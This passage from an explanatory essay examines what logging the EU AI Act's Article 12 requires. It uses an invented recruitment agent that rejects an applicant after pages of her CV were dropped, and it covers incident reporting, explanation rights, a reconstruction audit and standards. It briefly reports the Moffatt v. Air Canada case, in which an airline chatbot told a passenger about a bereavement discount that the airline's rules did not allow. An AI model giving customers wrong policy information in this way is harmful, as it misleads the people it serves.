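The argument is partly true by definition, since Janssen assumes a bare log that lacks the needed information and then shows that it is missing. Its importance depends on how many real logs are that bare. He accepts that the criterion would be trivial if records in actual use already contained categories and relations, and he proposes an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions. The first would have only an action log, the second would also have the origins of the information, and the third would have both of these and legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial. His report has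 no results yet.

The recruitment agent's trace would already pass much of the test. It shows where R-17's authority came from, that the rejection was pending a decision for almost two hours, and which CV text the proposal was based on. But it doesn't label data by legal category. If the provider labelled graduation years and dates of birth as information that reveals age, an investigator could list every model call that received such information.

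Someone has to assign these labels and keep them up to date, and a wrong label produces an answer that looks certain but is wrong. The labels also create a new index of sensitive facts about applicants. Janssen doesn't claim that Article 12 requires any of this. He relies more on Article 14, arguing that a record is no evidence that effective oversight was possible if nobody can tell from it whether a person could have intervened. A provider could reply that Article 14 governs design, and that it can prove the stop button works by pressing it in front of the auditor. This reply seems convincing about the button, but less so about whether a person could have stopped a particular rejection five months ago.

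A more serious limit for the applicant's complaint is that Janssen excludes fairness and non-discrimination from the criterion, because they are judgements about many cases rather than facts about one. An investigator could use a record that meets the criterion to establish whether the model received her graduation year, but not whether the employer discriminated.

### A record of how people and the agent shared the work

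The three readings so far concentrate on the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12. It attributes many serious failures to breakdowns between the people and the system, such as unclear roles, failed handovers, superficial reviews and uncorrected misunderstandings.

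The paper's minimum record has six elements. The examples apply them to the rejected applicant:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The agent passed the case to R-17 at 09:14:21, and R-17 returned it at 11:02:40 |
| Declared and observed role | The instructions say the agent only proposes, but recruiters approve 1,390 of 1,400 proposals |
| Oversight checkpoints | R-17 opened the original CV before approving, or did not |
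| Repair episodes | A recruiter noticed missing pages and had the software read the CV again |
| Grounding signals | The screen told R-17 that the agent had read two of the four pages |
| Final decision ownership | R-17 made the decision, in the role of recruiter for this vacancy |

The argument for logging the human reviewer's actions as well as the software's is strongest on risk. Article 12 requires the logging of events that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and surely one such situation is when a recruiter spends all afternoon approving CVs they have only half read. The software may have worked as designed, so a log of the software alone would show nothing wrong.

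The paper illustrates the schema with an invented hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's rules did not allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. A record of who was responsible for the chatbot's answers might have prevented the confusion. But the tribunal reached its decision without one, so the case is better evidence that companies need to assign responsibility clearly than that the law requires this kind of log.

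The main difficulty is the wording of the Act. Article 12 requires only remote biometric identification systems to record who verified a result, which implies that other systems need not. A difference between the declared and the observed role has to be calculated from many cases, so software can't record it as an event as it happens.

The time needed to record the data is a smaller problem if the approval screen captures the data automatically. If recruiters had to spend another 20 seconds entering information for each of the 1,400 proposed rejections, it would add about eight hours a month to the 140 hours the reviews take.

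Identifying human reviewers in the logs can conflict with their privacy. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) follows a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracking language model applications, partly to meet Article 12. The tool records activity by customer organisation, not by individual user. The paper describes the failure to identify human reviewers as a compliance gap, but warns that closing it would mean changing the login and logging systems and could conflict with data privacy. It cites the rule for biometric systems, so for most systems the gap may not be a breach. The privacy conflict still exists, because a log of which CVs each recruiter opened, and when, is also a detailed record of that recruiter's working day. The employer could store a code such as R-17 in the log and let only a few people look up the name, for a stated reason.

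### The complaint tested on all four

| Record | What happened? | Who decided? | Why? | Were others treated alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to record events | Main events, perhaps not linked | Perhaps only that someone approved | Unclear | Rejection rates, if the log includes every proposal |
| Reconstructible run | The whole chain, including the half-read CV | R-17, with authority from opening the vacancy | The agent's basis for its proposal | Rejection rates, and reruns with a changed CV |
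| Legal categories and relations | The whole chain | R-17, and whether R-17 could have refused | Also whether information about age reached the model | Outside the criterion |
| Interaction trace | Only together with a system log | R-17, and whether R-17 looked at the evidence | Also what R-17 saw and corrected | Whether recruiters correct some groups' cases less often |

The last column doesn't improve as the readings become stricter. To compare applicants, the employer needs a few facts about all of them, which a detailed record of one run can't provide. Suppose that in the month she was rejected, 100 of the 2,000 applicants were over 55, and the agent proposed rejecting 82 of them (82%) and 1,318 of the other 1,900 (69%). If age made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. The gap would not prove discrimination, since the older applicants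 may have applied for more competitive jobs, but it would justify comparing applicants with similar qualifications.

A text extractor that drops pages could harm older applicants more often, because they tend to have longer CVs. The reconstructed run is therefore not enough to clear the employer, even though the extractor's fault explains the rejection without reference to age. The employer can check whether older applicants were affected more often by counting extraction warnings by age group, provided it logged the warnings for everyone.

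Gaps in the record mainly put the employer at risk. Under EU employment equality law, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, which would be difficult without a usable record.

### Uses that set a practical standard

Other provisions require people to use the records, often at short notice, whichever reading of Article 12 is right. These uses are a better guide to what is sufficient than the word "appropriate" is.

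**Requests from authorities.** Article 21 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*) requires a provider to give an authority, on reasoned request, the documentation it needs to check conformity and access to the automatically generated logs the provider controls. The documentation must be in a language the authority can easily understand. The article doesn't expressly apply this requirement to the logs, but a provider that hands over 60,000 events without explanation can expect further questions.

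The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the provider another reason to keep good records. Market surveillance authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have either exhausted the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. A provider whose records are enough to assess conformity is less likely to have to disclose its code.

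**Serious incidents.** The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. There are also fixed limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
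| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

Proven age discrimination by the recruitment agent would normally be a serious incident under the definition in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, and the 15-day reporting limit would apply. If the same fault harmed applicants in several countries, it could count as a widespread infringement, which has a two-day limit. An unproven allegation may not yet make the employer "aware" of an incident, but the employer can't put off that question for long by not investigating. If it spends the first week requesting log exports, it will have little time left to establish the cause.

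The provider can submit an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. An engineer who finds the faulty extractor in the recruitment agent therefore shouldn't replace it until the provider has informed the authorities.

The Commission published draft guidance and a template for serious incident reports on 26 September 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that if the deployer can't reach the provider, for instance when the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. An employer could then have to report on an agent whose log it has never seen, which is another reason to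 secure a right to export the log.

**Explanations.** *Article 86* of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most Annex III systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, even if most of the evidence is in the provider's log. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) takes a similar view, noting that people often need an explanation before they can claim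 compensation or go to court.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR does so for automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 that, under the GDPR, Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

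Providing the algorithm is not enough, since few people could understand their own case from it. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a detailed description of every step is not enough either, for the same reason. The Court held that it might be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

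For the recruitment agent, "actually applied" means the prompt, model version and job criteria in use on the day of the rejection. Mondaq reports that the result Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer might differ from the actual profiling, and that the Court required an explanation of the profiling actually done. An employer would have the same problem if it told the applicant it had "many strong candidates" when the agent had counted three years of experience instead of eight. The employer could explain the rejection much better by rerunning the application with all four pages of the CV and telling her whether the proposal changed.

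The judgment applies directly only if the rejection counts as an automated decision. If R-17 genuinely reviewed the case, the applicant would rely on Article 86 instead. The employer may not know which rule a court will apply, so it makes sense to keep records sufficient for both.

For these uses, the reconstruction reading is the better working standard. The employer needs linked events and exact versions to explain a single rejection, and basic data on every applicant to answer a discrimination claim. Legal categories and interaction data are worth adding where software can capture them easily. This does not show that Article 12 itself requires all these records, and a provider accused of breaching only that article could still reasonably argue for the narrow reading.

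### A reconstruction test with 20 past runs

Many assessments check only that an audit trail exists. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's requirements into checks of two types: controls, which examine processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure how something performs. Their entry for audit trails is a control, as are all their other entries for human oversight. An auditor can add the missing test as follows:

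1. **Draw 20 applications at random** from the employer's applicant database, not from the agent's log, covering the past five months.
2. **Choose someone outside the team** that built or runs the agent. This person gets the log, the stored content and the instructions for use, but no help from the developers. If a question to the developers proves unavoidable, it counts as a missing link.
3. **Ask the same questions about each run**: what happened, who decided, on what information and under which rules. "Cannot determine from this record" should be an accepted answer, as it is in Janssen's planned experiment, so that nobody feels obliged to guess.
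4. **Check ten links per run**: application, extracted CV text, job criteria, model version, prompt version, proposal, policy rule, approval, email and delivery response.
5. **Compare the account with other records**, such as the email service's. The auditor should also include two staged runs with known faults, because a neat account can be wrong.
6. **Count the missing links and the hours.**
7. **Draft an explanation for three of the rejections** and ask a person with no technical background what they would challenge. If they can't tell, the explanation is too vague.
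8. **Request outcomes by age group** for one month, since none of the 20 reconstructions can supply them.

Suppose 14 of the 20 runs are complete and the other six are missing eight links in total, six of which are the text extractor's response. One repair would then fix most of the gaps. The true share of incomplete runs could be about 15% to 52%, or 290 to 1,040 of a month's 2,000 applications. Finding all 20 runs complete would be encouraging, but up to 14% of the others could still be incomplete.

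The time needed to reconstruct runs matters because of the legal deadlines. If the 20 runs took 34 hours, or 1.7 hours each, one complaint would be easy to handle, but reconstructing all 7,000 proposed rejections from five months at that speed would take 11,900 hours. To investigate an incident that may have affected many people, the provider must be able to search the log by model version, warning or age group, and the auditor should ask for a demonstration.

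The Act sets no pass mark, so the auditor and the company should agree on one beforehand. A reasonable one would allow no missing approvals or emails in any run, allow a few gaps elsewhere if their cause is documented, and require a draft explanation within one working day.

### Can software assess the records?

Researchers have begun to automate parts of compliance assessment. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, a November paper from the travel technology company Amadeus, sort logging problems into five types:

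- the log omits required kinds of event;
- fields are missing, or inputs and outputs are not linked;
- the company keeps the log for less than six months;
- people record events by hand, or the software records only a sample;
- the log doesn't identify the system version well enough to reproduce a result.

The software reads a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire. Fixed rules classify the answers by keyword, and a language model classifies those the rules can't. A second stage recommends fixes from a catalogue.

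The team tested it on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems. Two experts had identified 37 gaps in them, covering accuracy and robustness as well as logging and oversight. The software reached an F1 score of 0.831, against 0.533 for the best alternative. F1 combines the share of reported gaps that are real (*P*) with the share of real gaps that the software reports (*R*):

*F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

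The software scored 1, the maximum, on retention periods, where it only has to compare a stated period with six months. On average, 87% of the five repairs it ranked highest for each gap were relevant.

The results are promising for a first screening, though the sample is small and the experts labelled it with the same categories that the software uses. The bigger limit is that the software checks only a company's description of its logs, not the logs themselves. A provider that mistakenly believed its log contained every tool response would get a good result, even though the person reconstructing 20 runs would find that the extractor's warnings were missing.

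The categories also assume an answer to the legal question. Driouich and colleagues treat fields such as the operator's identity and a risk flag as mandatory, although Article 12 doesn't list them for most systems. Someone has to choose such a standard before a tool can apply it consistently.

### Who will settle the question

The European standards bodies will probably answer this question first. Their draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, links its requirements to levels of traceability. If the final version requires linked events and versions and the Commission cites it, the reconstruction reading will probably become normal practice without any change to the Act.

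Critics want outsiders to see more of how the drafters make that choice. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that CEN and CENELEC, which received the Commission's request for the standards in May 2023, are private organisations. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the minutes and working documents published and a better balance of interests among the drafters.

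Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public two days later. The suggestions don't bind the Commission, and they come when the logging draft is already well advanced.

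If a standard proved inadequate, the Commission could issue its own common specifications. European Ombudsman staff raised this possibility at the start of the inquiry. From December 2027, market surveillance authorities will apply whatever standards or specifications exist, and they may disagree at first. A provider can challenge their decisions in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice what "appropriate" traceability means.

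The Dun & Bradstreet judgment suggests how that Court might approach the question. The Court interpreted "meaningful information" in the GDPR by asking what the affected person needed in order to understand and challenge the decision. If it interpreted Article 12 by its purposes in the same way, a log that nobody could use to identify a risk would not comply, however many events it contained. Providers may wait a long time for an answer, since that case was registered in 2022 and decided in February 2025.
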